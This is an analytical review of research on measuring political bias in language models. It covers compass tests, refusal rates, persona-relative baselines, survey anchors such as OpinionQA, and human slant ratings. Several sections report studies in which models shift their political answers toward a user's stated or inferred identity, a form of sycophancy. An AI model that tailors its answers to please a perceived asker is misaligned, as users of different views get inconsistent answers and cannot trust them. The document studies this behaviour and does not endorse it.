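The wording of the question also affected the answers. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the statements, its position on the compass moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Both points are on the libertarian left, but they are further apart than the positions the test's website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten such paraphrases, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements.

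Röttger and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral on 23. Neither switched the other way on any statement. The researchers describe the free-text answers as more right-wing on economics and more libertarian on social questions, but the models may have disagreed more in free text whatever the subject.

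The published percentages imply that 11 of the 16 economic switches (69%) went to the right and 20 of the 26 social switches (77%) went in the libertarian direction. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, by Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel, classifies agreement as the left-wing answer to 10 of the 21 economic statements and the conservative answer to 25 of the 35 social ones. Random switches from agreement to disagreement would therefore go right 48% of the time and libertarian 71% of the time. With so few switches, the differences from the observed figures could be due to chance.

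### Refusals in current models

Current models still differ widely in how often they decline to take a position. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), GPT declined in 7% of its answers on abortion, while the other five assistants declined in 76% to 100%.

The same model can also refuse often on one task and rarely on another. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 83.6% of the questions from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. But when *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* tested how evenly models help with political requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 8%. A model that won't state its own view may still readily write an argument for someone else's, though the comparison is rough because the requests differ in content as well as form.

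Context can matter as much as the task. Gemini refused to answer 98% of Swiss referendum questions when given a brief version in German, but 13% when given the full context. It refused 54% of the brief versions in Romansh, a language spoken by a small minority in Switzerland.

Refusals make a position score hard to interpret if the personas answer questions that the default declines. Suppose the two personas are equally far apart on every question. By default, the model answers a fifth of the questions, always as its Democrat persona would, and declines the rest. If the researcher leaves out the refusals, the score is 0. If the researcher instead forces the model to answer every question, and the other answers fall exactly halfway between the personas, the score is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Neither score shows that a user would get no opinion on four out of five questions, so the refusal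 rate should appear next to the score.

### Stable direction, unstable position

When current models do answer, the general direction of their answers is often more stable than the exact position. Debevc and colleagues found that changing the prompt's language often moved a model's compass position by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the scale from −10 to 10, but usually did not change which persona's answers were further left or more libertarian. Larger models also leaned more consistently from one statement to the next, although the measured size of the lean still depended on the prompt.

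*PoliticsBench* (2026) also found stable averages. It put eight models through 20 four-stage role-play scenarios, and no model's average score moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale between the first and last stages. But averages can hide changes in individual answers. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 sensitive issues using five prompting techniques. Some positions changed with the prompt and others did not. When a dispute involved countries with different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used.

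The answer format can also change a model's position. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, showed models real posts by politicians. Each model answered five differently worded multiple-choice questions, wrote a reply to the politician, and wrote a comment to share with the post. Of the 2,000 posts shown to Gemma-3-12B, 1,460 had at least four of the five multiple-choice answers in agreement. The multiple-choice answer, the reply and the comment all expressed the same stance for only 49% of those 1,460 posts.

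Some of this disagreement comes from the measurement. Another language model classified the replies and comments, and human checkers found it right on 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments. If its errors were independent, a perfectly consistent model would appear consistent in only about 71% of cases. Many of the other disagreements were between a neutral answer and a side rather than opposite sides. Training Gemma-3-12B further as a chat assistant raised its share of neutral multiple-choice answers from 3% to 22%. It also reduced agreement between the five multiple-choice questions from 61% to 50%, but with neutral and unsure answers excluded, agreement stayed at about 68%.

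### When the asker names a party

Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether a model's default answer depends on who seems to be asking. They suspected sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's apparent beliefs or wishes. In April 2026, they collected 30,990 responses from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass, Pew's political typology quiz and Pew's opinion surveys.

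By default, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. The researchers then added one sentence before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and changed nothing else in the prompt. The table shows results for the 500 survey questions that most divided real Democrats and Republicans.

| Stated identity of the asker | Share of answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' |
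|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of each model's default |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and the progressive one raised it by 10 to 17. On the Political Compass, five of the six models moved from left of centre to right of centre when the asker was conservative. GPT-4o also moved right but stayed left of centre.

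To explain this asymmetry, Törnberg and Schimmel took the 30 most partisan questions and asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear. When the asker gave no identity, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time and the Republicans' preferred option 11% of the time. They named the Democratic option 87% of the time for a progressive asker and 19% of the time for a conservative one. When the models were asked to describe the unidentified asker in their own words, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic.

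Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a model partly fits its default answer to an imagined researcher who wants left-wing answers. On their account, a progressive asker changes the answer little because the model has already adapted to someone similar. If they are right, the default in a self-relative baseline is itself influenced by a persona, that of the imagined listener.

### Does the asymmetry show an imagined researcher?

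A ceiling effect could produce much of the asymmetry. If a model sides with Democrats on 70–77% of the questions, that share can rise by only 23 to 30 points but fall by 70 to 77. The progressive sentence produced between a third and three quarters of the largest possible rise, and the conservative sentence produced between a third and nine tenths of the largest possible fall. At the midpoints of the published ranges, the odds that an answer is closer to the Democrats' roughly triple for the progressive asker and fall to about a seventh of their original value for the conservative one. The shift is still larger for the conservative asker, but the gap is much smaller than the researchers' headline figure, an eightfold difference in how far the answers moved relative to the survey responses.

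That figure is limited because real Democrats spread their answers over several options, so a model that picks one option can't match them exactly. Once the model has picked the option closest to their overall pattern, a progressive asker can't bring it any closer.

A model with a fixed lean and ordinary sycophancy would also react unequally to progressive and conservative askers. For example, a model might have a default position of 30 on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right) and move halfway toward any asker who reveals a position. A progressive at 25 would move it 2.5 points to the left, and a conservative at 75 would move it 22.5 points to the right. The second shift is nine times as large, even though the model's default answer was not based on an imagined asker.

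Törnberg and Schimmel also point out that the models with the strongest default lean moved furthest for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They argue that a model with fixed political views should have resisted instead. But they acknowledge that a ceiling effect would produce the same correlation. So would the example above, since a model that starts further left has further to move. Differences in ability may also contribute. In the tests by Debevc and colleagues, the larger models leaned further left by default and followed persona instructions better. With only six models, the correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to pass the usual 5% significance test.

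The models' answers about the asker are weak evidence too. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that such reports can differ from the computation that produces a model's answers. A model that rates the Democratic option highest may also name it when asked what someone else wants to hear, as people often assume that others agree with them. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed the unidentified asker at 3.9 on average, close to the midpoint, which is hard to reconcile with an asker who wants the Democratic answer three quarters of the time.

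Stating that the asker is a university researcher hardly changed the answers. The models may already answer as if a researcher were asking, or this detail may have no effect on their answers.

In a more informative check, Törnberg and Schimmel replaced the researcher with an ordinary American answering a survey, a retiree who got the survey in the mail, or a student doing civics homework. If much of the left-wing lean came from an imagined academic, the first two should have reduced it considerably. On average, they moved the answers away from the Democrats' only about 7% as far as the conservative Republican did, and the student made almost no difference. For GPT-5, however, the ordinary American moved the answers 22% as far as the conservative did. These askers may carry political associations of their own, so the check can't rule out an effect from an imagined researcher, but it suggests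 that the effect is small for most of the models.

Törnberg and Schimmel say the left-wing lean is real under the prompts that researchers normally use, and they don't claim that it would vanish under a neutral prompt. Their coding of the Political Compass strengthens the case for a real lean. They code agreement as the right-wing answer to 36 of the statements and the left-wing answer to only 20, so the models scored left even though a tendency to agree with everything would have made them look right-wing.

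The large effect of a conservative asker doesn't depend on what the models assume about someone who names no party. The models' answers change when the asker names one, so a single default score can't describe how they respond to everyone.

### Separating the user's identity from the model's persona

A model could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a description of the user or as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Two experiments from 2026 separate the user's identity from the persona the model plays.

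*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that begin "You are a..." with prompts that begin "I am a...", using roles such as chief financial officer and employee of an environmental organisation. Three models answered questions from a German survey on environmental attitudes. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 10 for emotional concern and for beliefs about the environment, then measured how far each role moved it from its default position.

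| Model | Average shift with "You are" | Average shift with "I am" | Distance between the average positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 | 0.55 |

Kunkel and colleagues take GPT-5.2's small distance in the last column to mean that it makes little difference for this model whether the role belongs to the model or the user. But the roles shift the model in different directions, and these shifts can cancel out in an average position. The first two columns show that GPT-5.2 moved almost twice as far when it played a role as when the user claimed one, while Claude moved further when the user claimed one. A persona and a user's identity can therefore have effects of similar size, but they are not interchangeable.

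In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to comment on short factual accounts of events relevant to American politics, such as the effects of stricter air quality standards. Some prompts described the user as belonging to one of nine groups from Pew's political typology, some included the user's left-wing or right-wing opinion on the event, and some included both. Three language models, two of which were among the thirteen tested, rated each comment from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

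Describing the user as a member of a group moved all 13 models toward the views associated with that group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The models that reacted most to identity tended to react least to a stated opinion. Kimi-K2.5 moved up to 9 points to the right for some conservative groups, but moved slightly in the opposite direction when users gave an opinion without an identity. A sycophancy test that used only stated opinions would not have detected how strongly Kimi-K2.5 reacts to the user's identity.

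The researchers also gave five of the models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The choice of persona explained between 11% and 25% of the variation in the ratings. But playing a persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's identity or opinion shifted the ratings. The effects of the persona and the user mostly just added together.

An influence that shifts all three roles equally doesn't change the position score, but one that shifts only the default does. For example, if the Democrat persona is at 30, the default at 50 and the Republican persona at 70 without an imagined researcher, the score is 0.5. If the imagined researcher pulls only the default 10 points to the left, the score falls to (40 − 30)/(70 − 30) = 0.25, and the model seems to lean left because of the imagined researcher.

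Fu and colleagues found that personas did not protect models from the user's influence, which makes an equal shift more plausible. But they tested users with stated identities and opinions, not an imagined researcher. Exact cancellation is also unlikely if the Democrat persona is already near the end of the scale. If it moved only 5 points to the left while the other two moved 10, the score would be 0.43. Researchers can test whether the shifts cancel by giving the same description of the asker in all three roles, then repeating the measurement with other askers.

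### The default as one character among many

After its first stage of training, a language model can continue a text in the voice of almost any character. Further training makes it respond as a helpful assistant unless told otherwise. On this view, the default answer also comes from a persona, assigned by the developer rather than the researcher.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for this assistant inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, including consultant, bard, ghost and teenager, and gave 1,200 responses per role to the same set of questions. The researchers averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, for each role and separately for responses without an assigned role.

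Each average is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To map the roles more simply, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points differ most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant.

If each direction is scaled so that the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from the consultant end of the main direction. Along each of the next nine directions, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end, so it was much closer to the middle. In this sense, the default has an unusual position among those of the other roles.

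To test whether the main direction affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues altered the activations while the models were responding. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities fully. The models also drifted that way without intervention, especially when users were emotionally distressed or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. Practical requests, such as help with code, kept them close to the default. The researchers conclude that training only "loosely tethers" a model to its assistant persona.

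A nearly identical set of directions appeared in the version of Gemma that had not been trained as an assistant. This suggests that the later training selected a region of an existing map instead of creating a new one. However, none of the main directions is political, so the map doesn't show whether the assistant is closer to Democrats or Republicans.

The default could still be special if it revealed preferences that lie beneath every persona. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such preferences by repeatedly offering Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks and recording which one each model chose to complete. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts these preferences from the model's activations.

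The probe was trained on the default assistant's choices but also partly predicted those of other personas. An "evil" persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), yet the probe's predictions for that persona correlated positively with its actual preferences (0.24). The personas therefore seem to share some of the model's internal representation of preferences, even when they prefer different things. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that the personas share an underlying set of preferences. The choices were mostly between everyday tasks such as maths and writing, so political answers could work differently.

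If no such preferences exist, a self-relative baseline compares three characters: the assistant, the model's Democratic persona and its Republican persona. The position score can still describe how the assistant's answers relate to the other two sets of answers. It can't show that the assistant's answers are what the model "really" thinks, or that the personas hide what it thinks.

The assistant still deserves more attention than the other characters because it is the one most users talk to. Few people tell a chatbot to act as a Republican before asking about taxes. The developer also chose to train this character and can change it. Röttger and colleagues similarly argue that training a model to follow particular preferences makes tests of its default positions meaningful. They also recommend limiting claims to the setting tested, and testing models in settings that resemble how people use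 them.

Giving a model a questionnaire with no other instructions only approximates what users encounter. Chat products usually add instructions from the company, and some remember what users have said about themselves. In an invented example based on Törnberg and Schimmel's results, a model's answers are closer to those of Democrats than Republicans 74% of the time when users reveal nothing about their politics, 89% of the time when they reveal that they are progressive, and 29% of the time when they reveal that they are conservative. If 70% of users reveal nothing and the rest are split equally between progressives and conservatives, the average is 69.5%. That is close to the default of 74%, but conservatives who reveal their politics would get answers closer to those of Republicans 71% of the time.

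## Comparison with opinion surveys

An opinion survey can supply both anchors, so that only the default answer comes from the model. On whether government should do more, the invented model from earlier has a default of 60%, a Democratic persona at 90% and a Republican persona at 40%. Against its own personas it scores 0.6, which is closer to the Republican. Against Pew's April 2024 figures of 76% for Democrats and 28% for Republicans, it scores (60 − 76)/(28 − 76) = 0.33, which is closer to the Democrats. A training flaw that added ten points to all three of the model's answers would leave the first score unchanged but lower the second to 0.125.

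When researchers use survey responses as the baseline, the model doesn't have to imitate partisans and the prompt doesn't have to name a party. Researchers still have to decide which position is neutral, and the model's default answer can still change with the wording of the question or who is asking.

### How OpinionQA measures distance from the public

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a data set for comparisons of this kind. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group of US adults. Pew's data include each respondent's answers, party, age, religion and other characteristics, so the researchers could calculate how answers were distributed among the whole public and within each of 60 groups.

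The study tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, it recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option, left out refusals and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. One example uses text-davinci-003, the model that answered the 2023 questionnaire. When asked to answer as a Democrat how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, the model gave about 55% to "a great deal", 45% to "a fair amount" and almost nothing to the other two options. Among real Democrats in 2017, 43% said "a great deal", according to Axios' *Where Americans agree and disagree on gun control* (2017). Pew Research Center's *Bipartisan support for some gun proposals, stark partisan divisions on many others* puts the total for the first two options at 76%, so the persona left out the views of about a quarter of Democrats.

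To compare two distributions, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 1% of the answers by one option costs 0.01, and moving them by two options costs 0.02. For N options in a fixed order, the distance is

W = |F₁(1) − F₂(1)| + |F₁(2) − F₂(2)| + … + |F₁(N−1) − F₂(N−1)|

where F(k) is the share of answers that fall in the first k options. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the researchers define alignment on a question as 1 − W/(N − 1) and average it over all the questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

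For example, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 8,512 adults in January 2026 whether abortion should be legal. 23% said it should be legal in all cases, 37% legal in most, 28% illegal in most and 11% illegal in all. Suppose a model always answers "legal in most cases". To match the model's answers, the 23% and the 28% must each move by one option and the 11% by two, for a total of 0.23 + 0.28 + 0.22 = 0.73. The four shares add up to 99%, so the distance is 0.73/0.99 = 0.74, and the alignment is 1 − 0.74/3 = 0.75. The table shows the same calculation for other hypothetical models.

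| The model's answers | Distance from the public | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Always "legal in all cases" | 1.27 | 0.58 |
| Always "legal in most cases" | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Always "illegal in most cases" | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Always "illegal in all cases" | 1.73 | 0.42 |
| Each option a quarter of the time | 0.26 | 0.91 |

Unlike simpler measures, the distance accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a survey answered "a great deal", a measure that ignored order would treat "a fair amount" and "not at all" as equally wrong.

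However, the last row of the table shows that a model can score well without having any view on abortion. Picking options at random matches the public better than repeating any single answer does, because the public's answers are also spread across the options. A low alignment score can therefore mean that a model has unusual opinions or just that it always gives the same answer.

None of the nine models tested matched public opinion as well as the least representative of the 60 demographic groups did. Most were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The newest model, text-davinci-003, was among the worst, and it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. An early base model, ada, matched all five ideological groups, from very conservative to very liberal, more closely than any other model did. It was also the only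 model that did not generally get closer to a group when told to answer as a member of it. That is what one would expect from a model whose answers depended little on the prompt.

The distance has no direction, so researchers have to compare a model with at least two groups to find out which way it leans. Santurkar and colleagues report that text-davinci-003's alignment was 0.721 with liberals and 0.683 with conservatives, while ada's was 0.798 and 0.810. The gap for text-davinci-003 is small, about a ninth of the distance between neighbouring options on a four-option question. But the scores are averages that include questions on subjects such as health and personal relationships, where ideology may matter little. The lean also varied by subject, and on religion text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives.

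Later researchers have used the same distance to compare models with Democrats and Republicans. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, for instance, reports that six models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of 1,540 Pew questions.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses survey respondents to set the unit of measurement. It combines models' answers to 46 policy questions with those of real voters and finds the single dimension along which the answers differ most. Strong Democrats average −3 on this dimension and strong Republicans about +4.2. One point means the same for every model, unlike in a position score based on each model's own personas. But the midpoint between the two groups is about +0.6 rather than zero, and the dimension accounts for only 32% of the variation in answers.

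### GPT-4 as the average American

In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) used both survey data and self-generated reference points on the same 19 themes. In the first of their three tests, GPT-4 answered 19 questions from Pew's political typology quiz 200 times as an average American, with the questions in a new order each time. Its average answers stabilized after about 100 rounds.

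The researchers converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared these averages with the answers of real people in Pew's 2021 survey. They counted respondents as left-wing if they rated Joe Biden at 70 or more out of 100 and Donald Trump at 15 or less, and as right-wing if they did the reverse. This definition leaves out people on the left who disliked Biden. The researchers then fitted the same kind of straight line as in the 2023 study. The correlations in the table are calculated from the published share of variance each line explains.

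| Whose answers | Slope on left-wing Americans | Correlation with them | Slope on right-wing Americans | Correlation with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as an average American | 0.752 | 0.73 | 0.056 | 0.05 |
| Real Americans, averaged | 0.447 | 0.80 | 0.051 | 0.09 |

Motoki and colleagues conclude from the two slopes on left-wing Americans that GPT-4's average American is further left than the real one. But the correlations suggest the opposite, because the real average correlated more strongly with the left's answers than GPT-4's persona did.

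A slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. By this formula, the persona's answers varied 1.8 times as much from question to question as the real averages did. If the real averages kept their correlation with the left but had the persona's spread, their slope would be about 0.82, steeper than the persona's. The difference in spread is therefore enough to explain the result.

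Such a difference could arise without any political lean, because "average American" can mean either the average of the public's answers or one typical person. If 60% of the public answers yes, the average answer is 0.6, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. A model asked to play one typical American might reasonably say yes every time, which gives an average of 1. Its answers would then be more extreme than the public's average on every question, whichever side held the majority.

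The persona may still lean left, since its fitted answers are closer than the public's to those of left-wing Americans at both ends of the scale. Where left-wing Americans average 0, the lines predict 0.03 for the persona and 0.24 for the public, and where they average 1, the predictions are 0.78 and 0.69. But the same pattern would appear if the persona just gave more extreme answers than the public. The sample is also small, at 19 questions. If the two slopes were independent, the difference between them would be about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but this is only a rough guide because both lines use the same questions. Comparing the persona with the public question by question, and checking which side each gap favours, would be more informative than comparing slopes.

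The bottom row of the table also gives a real example of the problem with the 2023 study's test for bias. The American public itself, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.09, would count as biased toward the left.

The first test measures how accurately GPT-4 portrays the average American, a persona that is neither of the two anchors. It does not measure the model's default stance, since the prompt explicitly stated that the responses would not count as ChatGPT's own opinions. A model could portray the average American perfectly and still take a left-wing position when a user asks for its view, or portray the average American badly and take no position.

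GPT-4 also answered the quiz as a left-wing and as a right-wing American. The researchers had answers from the corresponding real groups, so they could have tested both anchors directly, but their published regressions use only the average American.

### Essays and images compared with the model's own

In the second test, GPT-4 generated its own reference points. The researchers had it summarize each quiz question as a short theme, such as "Offensive speech issues". For each theme, it wrote 20 one-paragraph opinion essays from a "general perspective", 20 from a left-wing perspective and 20 from a right-wing one. The researchers compared every general essay with every left-wing and right-wing essay, which gave 400 comparisons per side for each theme.

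The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes and to the right-wing ones on 4, with 2 ties. They leaned left most clearly on the size of government and on offensive speech, and right most clearly on American military supremacy and on whether the United States is superior to other countries. If each of the 17 untied themes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 5% of the time. A statistical test found no reliable difference between the two sides on four of the 19 themes. At most two of those four were ties, so at least two of the 17 untied results could easily be due to chance.

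Motoki and colleagues treat the general essays as representing what most people would get from ChatGPT. But few users would ask for a "general perspective", and a model might take the phrase to mean the majority's view, a compromise or a view from no particular side. The prompt also asked for arguments in defence of a point of view, so an essay that set out both sides would not have followed the instructions. The essays therefore come from three assigned perspectives, and none is strictly a default answer.

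The similarity scores came from RoBERTa, a smaller language model that others had trained to judge entailment, or whether one text follows from another. Entailment works in only one direction, so "Government should abolish income tax" implies that government should cut taxes, but the reverse is not true. The scores could therefore depend on how strongly an essay is worded as well as on the side it supports. If GPT-4 wrote milder essays for one side, the general essays might seem closer to that side.

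In the third test, ChatGPT wrote descriptions for OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E 3, which produced a general, a left-wing and a right-wing image for each theme. ChatGPT refused three of the right-wing requests, however. Three models then rated how similar the general version was to each of the others, from 0% to 100%. GPT-4V, which accepts images, compared the pictures, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 compared the written descriptions.

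| Grader | Average lead of the left-wing version, in points | Military supremacy: similarity to left / right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 23.9 | 20% / 85% |
| GPT-4 | 26.6 | 40% / 70% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 25.5 | 70% / 50% |

Two of the graders were versions of the model under test. The researchers graded in new sessions, so the graders could not see the earlier conversation, but they could still have the same biases as the tested model. If GPT-4 treats some left-wing ideas as common sense, it may include them in its general descriptions and then not grade them as left-wing. It might instead apply the same caricature of the right when grading as when writing the descriptions, and so rate the right-wing version as further away than a person would.

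Gemini's similar average makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to GPT-4's grading, although the two models' grades differed on which side was closer for 3 of the 19 themes, including military supremacy. But Gemini's grades only check the comparison between descriptions that ChatGPT wrote, not whether the right-wing descriptions resemble anything that right-wing Americans would ask for.

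The grading prompt may also have exaggerated the differences. It asked each grader to choose the more similar pair and explain the choice before giving any scores, which could have led graders to score the chosen pair much higher. The article lists the images in the order general, left-wing, right-wing. If the graders always received them in that order, a preference for the earlier of two options would have favoured the left. The test also used only one image per perspective, so it could not measure how much the scores would vary between images for the same request.

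### Survey questions without survey answers

In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) used no partisan personas, which they argue is closer to ordinary use. They put questions from the American National Election Studies and Pew to 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, ten times each.

Although the questions came from surveys, the standard did not. The researchers used no respondents' answers for the score, and instead classified each option on divisive subjects as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral. The basic score is the number of pro-Democrat answers minus the number of pro-Republican ones, divided by the total. They then reduce it for inconsistency:

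weighted score = basic score × (1 − entropy/log₂ 3)

Entropy is 0 when all the answers fall into one category and log₂ 3, about 1.58, when they are spread evenly over three. For example, a model that gives eight pro-Democrat answers and two pro-Republican ones has a basic score of 0.6 and a weighted score of 0.33.

The 41 models with enough valid answers averaged 0.23, ranging from −0.39 for one of Google's Gemma models to 1.00 for Claude 3 Sonnet and InternLM2.5, a Chinese model. The researchers classified 10 as left-leaning, 19 as centre-left, 12 as centre-right and none as strongly right-leaning.

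A score of zero on this scale does not represent the average American. The researchers count both "legal in all cases" and "legal in most cases" as pro-Democrat answers on abortion, but *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) reports that 36% of Republicans chose one of the two in January 2026. On this question, the public as a whole would have a basic score of 0.22 and a weighted score of 0.09. A model that always gave the public's most common answer, "legal in most cases", would score 1.00, the maximum. Anchoring the scale to survey responses would not fix this problem if the researchers combined the two "legal" options. The model would answer "legal" 100% of the time, compared with 84% of Democrats, so it would score −0.33, beyond the Democratic anchor.

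The study also made some use of personas. When a model gave no valid answer, Peng and colleagues tried a second prompt that used role-play to discourage refusals. They report that most models' answers to the two prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and conclude that the role-play made no meaningful difference. But when scores are mostly positive, cosine similarity can be high even if the answers differ. A model that scored 3, 4, 3 and 4 on four subjects with one prompt and 4, 3, 4 and 3 with the other would reach 0.96, even though every score had changed and the order of the subjects had reversed. The average response rate was 66%, and only 45% for closed models, which means many of the results cover only the questions that a model answered.

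### One model, two kinds of anchor

A direct test of self-relative baselines would score a model's default answers to a set of questions twice, once against the answers of its own partisan personas and once against those of real partisans. A search found no study that does this.

OpinionQA came close to using a self-relative baseline. Santurkar and colleagues had models answer 500 contentious questions both by default and as members of 22 groups, including Republicans, and they had human answers to the same questions. They compared both kinds of model answer with the human answers, but did not measure where the default fell between the personas. For each question and group, they kept whichever of three persona prompts worked best, which makes the personas look more accurate than they would with a single prompt chosen in advance. Even so, the models matched some groups better than others.

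The 2025 study by Motoki and colleagues uses survey data to compare GPT-4's portrayal of an average American with the public, and self-generated texts and images to compare its "general" output with its partisan output. Both comparisons could indicate a left-leaning bias for unrelated reasons, so their agreement does little to validate the self-relative one.

The best available evidence is indirect and concerns text-davinci-003, which leaned toward its own Democrat persona in the 2023 study and somewhat toward real liberals in OpinionQA. The two methods found a lean in the same direction, despite using different questions and prompts. The size of the lean can't be compared, because the 2023 study gives a position between two personas, while OpinionQA gives a pair of distances averaged over subjects that often have little to do with party politics.

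### Which public, and in which year?

Surveys provide anchors for one population at one time. In 2007, 63% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases, according to Hartig and colleagues. By 2026, the figures were 84% and 36%. A model that gave one of those answers 70% of the time would score −0.29 with the 2007 anchors, to the left of the Democrats, and 0.29 with the 2026 anchors, between the two parties. Model developers collect training text from many years, so it isn't obvious which year's survey to use.

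Even surveys from the same month can differ. In July 2019, 58% of Americans told Pew's telephone interviewers that abortion should be legal in all or most cases. In an online survey that began later that month, the figure was 61%. A three-point difference has little effect on a position score when the parties are 48 points apart, but it can change the score considerably when they nearly agree.

Using a survey as a baseline also means choosing a population. OpinionQA covers only the United States, while many of the models it could test have users around the world. Even there, Pew chooses its panel members at random, but most of the people it approaches never take part. In the January 2026 survey, 92% of the panel members Pew contacted responded, but the response rate was 3% when counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had left it. Pew gives more weight to the answers of under-represented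 groups, which helps only if respondents hold similar views to non-respondents in the same group. Santurkar and colleagues add that some respondents may give the answers they consider socially acceptable. If models have learned to give such answers too, survey anchors could hide part of the error they are meant to reveal.

Even a perfectly accurate survey would describe what people think, not how a model should answer. Santurkar and colleagues say that matching public opinion may be undesirable because a model would also reproduce the public's prejudices. They describe their measures as probes of a model's behaviour and warn developers not to treat them as targets.

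Finally, surveys require answers that researchers can count. OpinionQA places options such as "neither" in the middle of the scale, which treats having no preference as a moderate opinion. People's views can also be hard to place on a single scale. A third of Americans told Pew that two statements each described their views at least somewhat well: that the decision to have an abortion belongs solely to the pregnant woman, and that an embryo is a person with rights. A chatbot that explained both positions might represent these people better than any of the four options on legality, but researchers could not score its response with the Wasserstein distance.

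## Comparison with human raters and paired requests

Surveys can't score a response that explains both sides of an issue, but people who read it can judge whether it favours one of them. In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University collected 180,126 such judgements from 10,007 Americans, 18 from each. They asked 24 models from eight companies questions on 30 political topics, then showed respondents the answers without naming the models. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, from Westwood's Polarization Research Lab, describes the task as a head-to-head comparison.

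*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether the United States should keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model argued for abolition, citing fairness and the value of human life. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents saw its answer as left-leaning. A Google model presented strong arguments for both sides, and respondents saw its answer as neutral.

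### From judgements to a slant score

A comparison between two answers only shows which one looks further left. A standard way to turn many comparisons into scores, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a number and assumes that

P(A looks further left than B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

where a and b are the two answers' numbers. If readers pick A 73% of the time, a is one unit higher than b. But adding ten to both numbers leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can rank the models without showing which of them, if any, is neutral. If all 24 models leaned left equally, readers would have no reason to pick one over another.

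Finding a neutral point requires a further question. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the researchers asked respondents whether an answer was slanted and in which direction, then averaged the replies. For example, if "left" counts as −1, "not slanted" as 0 and "right" as 1, an answer that 50% of readers say leans left, 35% say is not slanted and 15% say leans right scores −0.35. The 180,126 judgements come to about 250 for each combination of model and topic, so chance would typically move such a score by about 0.05. A score of zero can mean either that readers see no slant or that equal numbers see a slant in each direction.

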